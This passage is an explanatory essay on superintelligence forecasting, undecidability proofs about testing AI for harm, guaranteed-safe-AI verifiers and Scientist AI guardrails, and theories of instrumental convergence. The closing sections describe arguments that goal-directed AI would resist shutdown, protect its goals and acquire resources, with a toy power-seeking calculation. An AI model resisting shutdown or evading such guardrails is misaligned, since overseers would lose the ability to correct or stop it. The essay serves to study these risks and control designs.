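These calculations measure time from the full automation of AI research, so predicting a calendar date also requires forecasting when that will happen. Published forecasts are mostly about other events.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines that arrival as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An Automated Coder could still depend on people to choose which research to do.

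| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Survey of AI researchers and theorists, 2012–13 | A machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | Median 2040 |

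*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), a survey with 170 responses from about 550 invitations, asked how likely superintelligence would be soon after human-level machine intelligence. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty, so most respondents considered a sudden intelligence explosion unlikely.

Part of the gap between 2028 and 2040 comes from the forecasts being made in different years, and part comes from their definitions, which can matter more than any other factor. *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (Wesney, 2026) reports that experts' median date moves by more than seventy years when a survey asks about automating all occupations instead of all cognitive tasks. Many occupations involve physical work, so some difference is reasonable, but seventy years is longer than most forecast horizons.

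Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model to predict the same event, but their forecasts were two years apart, so definitions can't explain the gap. They chose different parameters. Beyond those, Lifland guessed in an AI Futures Project discussion, the main cause is "a pure vibes-level difference" about how far to extrapolate recent progress.

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project gives a simple way to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers now work twice as fast with AI, a gain of 1 over their unaided speed. He expects the gain to double every five months and puts the Automated Coder at a twentyfold speed-up, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. The group also cites a METR study that found a speed-up of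 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thinks the way it recruited participants biased this result downwards. Starting from a speed-up of 1.2, a gain of 0.2, the same calculation gives 33 months.

The group also extrapolates time horizons and company revenue, and all three methods give similar dates. Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident as a result. But the agreement isn't strong evidence, because the same people chose the parameters for all three and concede they may have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views.

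All the August forecasts are conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slowed progress, the real date would be later, but the forecasts wouldn't be wrong. Until August, the group hadn't been clear about this condition, and some members had been assuming the opposite of what its documents implied.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Müller and Bostrom note that predictions of advanced AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. The median in their own survey was 27 years ahead. In a poll they report from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of respondents thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% answered "never". These forecasts are hard to score because their dates are still in the future.

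More detailed forecasts are easier to check. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that ends in superintelligence. The AI Futures Project now estimates that real progress is 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. It also says the scenario was wrong to predict that China would have merged its AI projects by mid-2026. Other forecasts have underestimated progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, while METR now estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed.

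Forecasters also revise their dates quickly. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. In the same update, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), Lifland moved his earlier from early 2032. Another year of data may not reduce the uncertainty. In a reply to a reader, one of the group's forecasters expects it to shrink on average but says it "could easily go up", because a later date would spread the probability over more years.

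### Time horizons and their ceiling

The best-known warning sign is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Its doubling time fell from about seven months to about three after 2024, according to Chan and colleagues, which is the kind of change a monitor would look for. But METR is running out of tasks long enough to test the best models. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated.

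According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR estimated a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for the next leading model, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. The estimate could be off by more than a factor of three, which is too imprecise to detect a change in doubling time.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In the easier range, a small gain in ability lengthens a model's time horizon a lot, which could look like acceleration.

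METR published a new version on 20 November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of its report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Choosing what to investigate is a large part of research, so a rising horizon on programming tasks may be a poor measure of how close AI is to doing all of a researcher's work.

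Time horizons differ too much between kinds of task for one number to cover them. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, horizons for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas would be years to decades at 50% reliability, but hours or days at 90%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that real work is messier than the benchmarks. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict.

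### Indexes and inside evidence

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on a single scale, so it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. In August the AI Futures Project put the leading score at 161, rising by 15 points a year. The group treats each extra point as multiplying "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) by the same factor. Ordinary exponential progress therefore appears as a straight line, and acceleration would bend it upwards. Epoch calculates the index itself, but it can't include models that companies haven't released.

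Measures of automation track the feedback loop more directly, and they are self-reported by companies. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's figure for the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 working days of AI agents for every human working day. Neither number measures how much faster research is going, since an agent can, for example, work for three days on something that a person would have skipped.

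The most direct evidence so far comes from METR, which examined internal data at Anthropic between August and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though the factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR is confident that faster growth in compute isn't the cause, and it attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff claimed to work up to twelve times as fast. METR also warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the gain.

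A doubling between two periods doesn't establish an intelligence explosion, since a single step up to a new steady rate would look the same. Mowshowitz argues that the results for publicly released models fit such a step beginning with Mythos, but that the results for unreleased models rule it out. Including the unreleased models also raises the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

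## The proof that no general test for harm exists, and designs that avoid it

Forecasts and warning signs concern when a superintelligence will arrive. Whether it will do harm is a separate question, which somebody could in principle try to answer by inspecting its program before running it. A well-known argument holds that no method of inspection can work for every program. The argument rests on a result from the 1930s about programs that never stop, so it doesn't depend on data about AI or on when a superintelligence arrives.

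### The halting problem

A program that prints "hello" stops, but one whose only instruction is to go back to its own beginning runs forever. For other programs, it is harder to tell. For example, a program could check whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, and stop at the first one that isn't. It would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742, is false. Running the program may not show whether it ever stops, because however long it has been running, it might still stop later.

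The halting problem is to write one program that takes any program and its input, and always reports correctly, in a finite time, whether that program would stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. Suppose somebody had written such a program, called Halts. Anyone could then use it to build another program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program P and works as follows:

1. It uses Halts to find out whether P would stop if given its own text as input.
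2. If the answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.

When Contrary is given its own text, it loops forever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts an endless loop. Halts is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Computer scientists call the halting problem undecidable, which means that no single program can answer it correctly for every input.

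### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this result to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They first made the argument in a 2016 preprint. They describe a superintelligence as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world through its output. Containing it would require a function Harm(R, D), which decides whether running R on D would harm people, and a controller that lets R run only if the answer is no. Harm must be computed without letting R affect the outside world, since otherwise the test could do the damage it was meant to prevent.

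The proof that no such function exists has five steps:

1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anybody.
2. Build a program called HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then carries out an action that harms people.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful action only if T stops. So it harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise it doesn't.
4. Apply Harm to HaltHarm. The answer also settles whether T stops.
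5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

These steps are not specific to harm. If HaltHarm played the national anthem instead of hurting people, the same reasoning would show that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever play the anthem. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, is the general version. It says that no program can decide, for all programs, whether they have a given behavioural property, unless every program has it or none does. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, traces the core of the argument to Rice.

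Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem for "any non-trivial property" of a program, which is too broad, because the theorem covers only properties of what a program does. Properties of how a program is written are a useful exception. For example, a program can easily check whether another has fewer than a hundred lines or contains a certain command.

Alfonseca and colleagues also infer from Rice's theorem that people may not be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived, because superintelligence is a behavioural property too. But the inference applies only to a general test that judges programs from their code. Anyone can find out whether a system can beat a team of experts at a given problem within a year by letting them compete for a year. METR's difficulties in measuring the best models are practical and don't result from undecidability.

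### What a cautious checker can do

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if a control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A controller that blocks everything never lets harm through, and it fails this definition only because it also blocks harmless programs. So the theorem leaves room for a checker that blocks every harmful program and some harmless ones.

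A very small checker for the halting problem shows how this works. It reads a program without running it, and accepts the program only if every loop has the form "repeat N times", with N written out as a number. It also rejects any program that can call itself or create new instructions while running. It would accept this one:

```
repeat 100 times:
    repeat 50 times:
        read the thermometer
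        add the reading to the total
```

Multiplying the numbers gives at most 100 × 50 × 2, or 10,000, instructions. The same multiplication works for every program the checker accepts, so all of them stop (provided each single instruction does). The checker rejects the next program, which is Euclid's method for finding the largest whole number that divides both a and b:

```
while b is not 0:
    replace (a, b) with (b, the remainder of a divided by b)
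```

Euclid's method always stops, because the remainder gets smaller each time and cannot fall below zero. But the checker rejects it because the program doesn't include a fixed number of repetitions. The checker also rejects anything designed to run until somebody switches it off, such as a web server or the software in a pacemaker. It rejects a program that adds up a list of unknown length, too, unless the programmer sets a maximum, such as a million entries.

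A more sophisticated checker could accept Euclid's method if the programmer pointed out which number shrinks and the checker could confirm it. The Linux operating system has a checker of this kind, the eBPF verifier, for small programs that users load into its core. It rejects any program it cannot show will stop.

Such improvements never get rid of all the false alarms. Suppose a cautious checker rejected only a finite number of programs that stop. Somebody could add those programs to the checker as a list of exceptions, and the result would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So every cautious checker must reject infinitely many programs that stop. By the same reasoning, every cautious test for harm must reject infinitely many harmless programs. This matters in practice only if the rejected programs include useful ones.

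If harm were a single command with a known name, a cautious test would be easy to write. It would reject any program that contains the command or can create new instructions. HaltHarm contains the command, so the test would reject it without working out whether T stops. But it would also reject HaltHarm when T runs forever and nobody gets hurt.

Unlike the preprint, the journal version of the paper concludes that people must at best accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when they decide whether a machine is harmful. That is correct, but the errors can all be rejections of harmless programs, so the checker doesn't have to let any harm through.

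### Whether a superintelligence could be checkable

Alfonseca and colleagues consider formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of particular programs. They dismiss it because it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. They argue that a superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input and could simulate any other program, so predicting its behaviour would mean predicting the behaviour of every program.

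CSER objects that a system able to run any program need not do so. As Turing pointed out, a person with pencil and paper can also simulate any program. But people have reasons for what they choose to calculate, and engineers could build an AI so that it doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines. CSER compares the theorem to the mathematical result that no procedure can prove or refute every statement, even though particular statements such as Pythagoras' theorem can be proved. In the same way, engineers can prove things about a particular program that they wrote with verification in mind. For example, seL4, the core of an operating system, has a formal proof that its code is correct.

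Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver problem to show how hard containment is, but it also shows that particular cases of a problem can be solved even when no program can solve them all. A busy beaver is a simple idealised computer that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all those with the same number of internal states. No program can identify the busy beavers of every size. When their paper appeared, nobody had identified the five-state busy beaver, because about 40 candidates seemed to run forever and nobody could prove that they did. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof.

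How hard a program is to judge depends more on its structure than its size. Busy beavers are by definition the most extreme machines of their size, whereas engineers can give a large program a simple structure. This weakens Alfonseca and colleagues' argument that a superintelligence would be even harder to judge because it would have far more states.

CSER's suggestion would be costly for current AI agents, though, because they write and run new programs as part of their work. A checker could instead require the AI to supply a proof with each program. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that a few hundred lines of code written by humans are enough to do it. (If an AI rewrites itself, someone also needs proofs about its successors, which raises further problems.)

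None of this makes a superintelligence predictable in practice. CSER concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences, which it considers a serious source of risk. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people cannot consistently predict a smarter system's specific actions, even if they know its goals. A cautious checker only has to establish that certain things will not happen, which requires much less than a full prediction, but somebody has to specify those things.

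### Harm has no agreed definition

The proof assumes that the programming language contains an operation that harms people. Real systems instead produce text, purchase orders or motor signals, and whether these do harm depends on what happens next. The instruction to take two tablets may cure one patient and kill another. So a test for harm needs both a definition of harm and a way to predict the effects of an output.

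Dalrymple and colleagues call harm a vague predicate because people disagree about whether borderline cases count as harm. As a starting point, they offer a definition based on causal models. It assigns each possible outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation a default utility, which represents what people would normally expect. An event causes harm if the outcome is worse than the default and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

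Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug that leads to a utility of 0.4, when another drug would have led to 0.9. If the default is 0.7, the doctor caused harm. If the default is 0.3, because patients with this disease usually do very badly, the doctor caused no harm, even though the better drug was just as available. The definition is exact, but somebody still has to choose the default and the utilities, and most of the disagreement is about those choices. Dalrymple and colleagues say that applying the definition in a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge".

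Engineers could instead use a measurable proxy for harm, such as the number of hospital admissions. This might work well until a capable system tries to keep the number low, because it could make hospitals harder to reach. This is an example of Goodhart's law, often summarised as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A third option is to require something stricter than the absence of harm but easier to define. For example, nobody has a complete formal definition of a pedestrian, but engineers can require a car to keep a certain distance from every object. Dalrymple and colleagues call such requirements "conservative", meaning they are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Like the rule about loops, they exclude some harmless behaviour.

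### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of designs with three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The design works as a cautious checker. The verifier doesn't have to reach a verdict on every conceivable AI, because a system isn't approved unless the verifier can establish that it is safe enough.

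Each component can be more or less rigorous.

| Component | Weak version | Strong version | In a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Roads, weather, other vehicles and pedestrians |
| Safety specification | The general impressions of human judges | Formal rules that cover a wide range of dangers | A ranked set of driving rules |
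| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven upper limit on the probability of failure | A limit on how often the car breaks a rule |

In the formal definition, a policy π determines what the AI does after any history of observations and actions. For each state of the world and each action, the world model m gives a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. The specification ψ assigns each policy and model pair a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the AI follows the rules. The verifier calculates or estimates ψ(π, m), and the AI qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range.

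The model gives a set of distributions rather than one because some uncertainties don't have reliable probabilities. For example, nobody knows the exact chance that a particular pedestrian will step into the road. The model can list both possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier then has to show that the car stays within the rules in either case. The guarantee is then harder to obtain but depends less on guesses about human behaviour.

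Even a perfect proof is only about the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, then the AI meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in a thousand, this falls to 37% after a thousand steps. If ε is one in a million, it is still 99.9% after a thousand steps, but it falls to about 92% after a day (86,400 steps) for a system that acts once a second. The proof does not establish the value of ε, so the guarantee is only as reliable as an estimate, from observation or expert judgement, of how often the model fails.

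To reduce this dependence, the design can include a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. If they differ, a simpler backup system takes over. Approving an AI for a limited period also helps, because the verifier then has fewer steps to cover.

### The dispute over world models

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols and cannot guarantee anything about the physical world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but the guarantee didn't cover a short circuit or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave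 about 80% of it.

Biology is even harder to model. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model may correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if it cannot predict the exact temperature. Similarly, one could show that a virus cannot infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating a whole body. A cautious test like this would also reject some useful gene therapies.

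This is a good answer to the demand for exactness, but a simplified model is conservative only if it includes every way harm could occur. Dickson points out that genetic material could harm people without being part of a virus, and a test for infection wouldn't detect that. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proving synthesised DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. His estimate is rhetorical, but gaps in knowledge like this prevent anyone from knowing that a model has left nothing out.

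Dalrymple and colleagues have a more general argument that good enough world models are possible. An AI can seriously endanger humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which requires an accurate model of the world. So if such an AI can exist, such a model can too. But people may not be able to read and audit a model inside a neural network. A verifier also has to set limits on everything that could go wrong, whereas an AI with a plan only has to predict the results of that plan.

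Yu (2026) concludes in the review *Towards Safe World Models* that predictive accuracy is not enough to establish that a world model is safe. Errors can also enter through the system's observations, its memory or the way it evaluates plans, and later updates can preserve them.

Some of the disagreement comes from conflating different claims. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, call mathematical proof the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence, and Dickson aims many of his objections at that claim. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend guaranteed safe AI as one of several lines of research and accept guarantees weaker than certainty. The defence of their approach describes it as suitable for electricity grids and supply chains but not for chatbots or situations dominated by chaotic dynamics.

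It also sets an upper limit on capability, which matters more for superintelligence. The approach is meant for AI systems that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles by reasoning and simulation alone. A system that could might act in ways that no existing world model includes. The demanding definition of superintelligence used at DeepMind seems likely to include systems above that limit.

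### Cost and recent results

Formal verification has always been expensive because it requires highly specialised work. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of this work. They also argue that the cost would be spread over many systems, because developers can reuse a good specification and good tools for the next AI but must repeat expensive tests for every new model.

Writing proofs has already become much easier. Tegmark (2025) reports in *Provably Safe AI* that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write the program as well as the proof, it succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. His group is applying the method to the messaging app Signal.

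Progress in AI has also changed the largest programme in this area, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA (2025) said in November that it was abandoning a planned competition to choose a team for the programme's machine-learning research. General AI models had improved faster than expected, and the organisers thought they would probably not have selected any of the applicants. The money now goes to mathematical tools. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes an open-source toolkit that would let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified products, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first uses.

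In these areas, people can state exactly what they want. They can completely specify a chip or a messaging app and verify much of its behaviour without modelling society or the human body. Dickson predicted this pattern, arguing that AI would help with proofs but that modelling and specification are the greatest difficulties. Research on modelling and specification is less advanced. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for world models that an AI learns from experience and that people can analyse formally, but it presents this as a vision and cites early results for some of the parts.

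Verified software could still greatly improve safety by removing many of the weaknesses that a hostile AI might use. This would constrain what a superintelligence can do in practice, without requiring a definition of harm.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which estimates the probability of harm instead of trying to prove there will be none. It has no goals of its own and doesn't act in the world. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer.

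Developers first train current language models to imitate human text, and because people sometimes lie, the models can learn to produce lies. Bengio and colleagues would instead train Scientist AI to explain why people write what they write. It could then understand deception, and predict when an agent will deceive, without having any reason to deceive.

They suggest using it to help human scientists, to assist with building more capable AI safely, and as a guardrail for AI agents. As a guardrail, it would examine each action that an agent proposes, estimate the probability of various harms, and block the action if the risk is above a threshold that people have chosen. The estimate takes every theory into account, weighted by how well the data support it:

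P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, theory) · P(theory | data)

Suppose there are only three theories about what an action would do.

| Theory | Probability, given the data | Probability of harm if the theory is true | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| B | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
| C | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

The estimates add up to about 0.6%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.2% would block the action. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would put the risk at 0.01% and allow the action. Most of the risk comes from a theory that is probably false, so Bengio and colleagues want the system to keep track of its uncertainty and not settle on one explanation.

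This approach also deals with undecidability, because estimating a probability doesn't require a correct yes or no answer for every program. It makes the vagueness of harm easier to handle too, because the estimate can include uncertainty about whether people would count an outcome as harm. People would still have to decide which harms to ask about and how much risk to accept.

The threshold has to account for the number of actions. If a guardrail allows a one-in-a-million risk for each action, and agents take a million independent actions at that level, the probability of at least one harmful event is 63%. If one company ran the 20 million automated researchers that Chan and colleagues consider possible, and each took one such action a day, there would be about twenty harmful events a day on average, so the threshold would have to be far lower. Very low probabilities are also the hardest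 to estimate, since there are few past cases to learn from.

### Objections to Scientist AI

The estimates are only as reliable as the theories behind them. If the system in the example had not included theory C, and had divided its confidence proportionally between the other two, the estimated risk would fall to 0.1% and the action would go ahead. A superintelligent agent may well propose actions whose effects depend on something no existing theory covers.

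Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would make Scientist AI safer as well as more accurate. The correct probabilities are the single best solution to its training objective, and more computation makes the system more likely to get close to them. They cite evidence that current AI systems, by contrast, become more prone to deception as developers train them with more compute. But a guarantee that a system will eventually reach the correct probabilities doesn't show how close it is now. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* makes this point about all guarantees of this type. A calculation that is still running may have missed an important possibility. More computation also cannot supply data that nobody has collected.

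It is also uncertain whether the system would remain without goals. A forecast of an election could affect the result, and a system that benefited from being right might learn to make forecasts that come true because people believe them. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues propose to keep the system's training objective independent of its effects on the real world, and to ask it about a hypothetical world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence.

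These measures apply to the predictor but not to the people who use it. Someone could ask the predictor which action is most likely to achieve a goal, take that action, and ask again. Together, the person and the predictor would act as an agent. If a program replaced the person, the result would be an AI agent with an excellent model of the world.

Competition from ordinary agents may be the greatest obstacle. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the leading AI companies increasingly focus on agents that can plan and act on their own, because such agents could do most of the work that people do. The guardrail is partly a response to this, since a company could install it without giving up its agents. But the guardrail may need knowledge comparable to a superintelligent agent's to judge what the agent's actions would do, and it has to run before every risky action. It would also block some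 harmless actions. A company that leaves it out avoids the extra computation and delay, and most of the people an accident would harm are outside the company. Each developer decides how much risk everyone else has to accept unless a law or an agreement requires a guardrail and sets its threshold.

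## Subgoals that most goals would share

A guardrail such as Scientist AI has to judge the actions of an agent that may be more intelligent than the guardrail's builders. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues by contradiction that nobody can consistently predict what such an agent will do. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no such person exists.

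The proof refutes only the claim that someone can predict every decision. A beginner who sees that a chess position allows checkmate in one move can predict that a strong program will play it, without being able to play as well as the program. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can be better than guesses, and that people may be able to predict an overall outcome without knowing the steps. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue knew it would try to win without knowing which move it would make next.

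### Predicting the winner

This difference is central to the reply Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is the chess program Stockfish 17. They can't predict its moves, because that would require them to play at least as well as it does, but they can easily predict that it would beat them. They expect that as AI systems acting in the real world get smarter, it will become harder to predict exactly what they will do but easier to predict that they will reach the outcome they are aiming for.

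This prediction works because everyone knows Stockfish is built to win. Suppose someone had secretly built an equally strong program to lose every game as quickly as possible. Spectators who didn't know this would confidently predict a win, and the program's skill would make them wrong more often.

The philosophers Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that assuming we know an AI's goal assumes away most of the problem. If a goal is just a summary of behaviour, as when we say rabbits want carrots because they tend to eat them, nobody can know the goal without already being able to predict the behaviour. If the system acquires its goal in training, nobody can be sure which goal it acquired. A robot trained to find a red square in a maze may have learned to like the colour red, and might paint the floor red if it gets some paint. Engineers would avoid this problem if they could write a goal directly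 into the system, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this a fantasy for systems that learn the way current ones do.

They also argue that prediction may be impossible in principle. If a fairly simple procedure could tell whether an intelligent system would do harm, the system could run it on itself and know the result of its own deliberation before deliberating. They think no intelligent system can know this with certainty, though they defend the premise as intuitive rather than proving it. But the premise seems too strong for the conclusion, because a safety test only has to rule out harmful choices. Somebody planning a dinner may not know in advance whether they will choose pasta or ratatouille, and can still be practically certain that they won't decide to poison the guests.

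### Drives without a known goal

Instrumental convergence is an attempt to predict part of a system's behaviour without knowing its goal. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment. People who found a giant alien machine might not know what it was for, but if it contained superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, because that is useful for many purposes.

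Steve Omohundro applied this kind of reasoning to AI in 2008, starting from the economic theory of rational agents. As *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises his argument, an efficient goal-directed system would try to become more efficient, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources and avoid destruction or shutdown, whatever its main goal. Nobody has to program these drives into it. For example, a system that is rational about its goal has a reason to stay in operation, because being disabled would end its progress towards almost any goal.

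Bostrom gives a similar list in *Superintelligence* (2014): self-preservation, preservation of the system's goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. He argues that even an AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of π would often have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and remove potential threats. People could be a threat, and they are also made of physical resources. Bostrom concludes, with many qualifications, that this begins to suggest existential catastrophe as the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

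If this is right, it would be a very useful predictive constraint on direction, because it wouldn't require anyone to solve the problem that Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. But Bostrom's argument is informal, and terms like "many situations" and "a wide range of goals" leave it unclear how strong the prediction is.

### Counting end states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns part of the idea into a theorem. It models the world as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. The action the agent chooses in each state determines the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. Every state has a reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The main theorem is about agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, so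 the only rewards that matter are those where the agent ends up.

A toy case shows how the reasoning works:

```
start -- continue  --> junction --> A, B or C (the agent chooses)
start -- shut down --> S
```

Once the agent reaches A, B, C or S, it stays there forever. Suppose that nothing is known about the agent's goal, so the rewards of these four end states are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward. The best one is A, B or C three times in four, so there is a 75% probability that the optimal policy avoids shutdown. With n end states behind "continue", the probability is

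n/(n + 1)

so 99 end states give 99%.

Turner and colleagues don't need random draws, however. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be distributed among the four end states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the largest reward at A, B or C. The general theorem applies when one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, as {A, B, C} contains a copy of {S}. For any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards then favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Turner and colleagues are counting these rearrangements when they claim that "most" reward functions make it optimal to seek power.

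They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game goes to a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of different long-run outcomes. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore make it optimal not to die immediately, even though hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring system.

The "power" of a state here is roughly how well the agent could do from that state, averaged over all the goals it might have. If the rewards in the toy case are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the power of S is 0.5, the average of one draw, and the power of the junction is 0.75, the average of the best of three draws. An agent that continues is seeking power in this sense, whether or not it gains any control over people. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when such behaviour would disempower anyone else.

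### What the count depends on

The result holds only for a patient agent. An agent that cares only about its next step would compare the reward at the junction with the reward at S and choose shutdown half the time.

It also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. In the toy case, the agent has a 75% probability of avoiding shutdown only because shutdown is one of four end states, and it has the same probability of avoiding A. If the agent could shut down after finishing any one of three jobs, and might care which one it had finished, shutdown would count as three end states against the other three. The agent would then be as likely to shut down as not.

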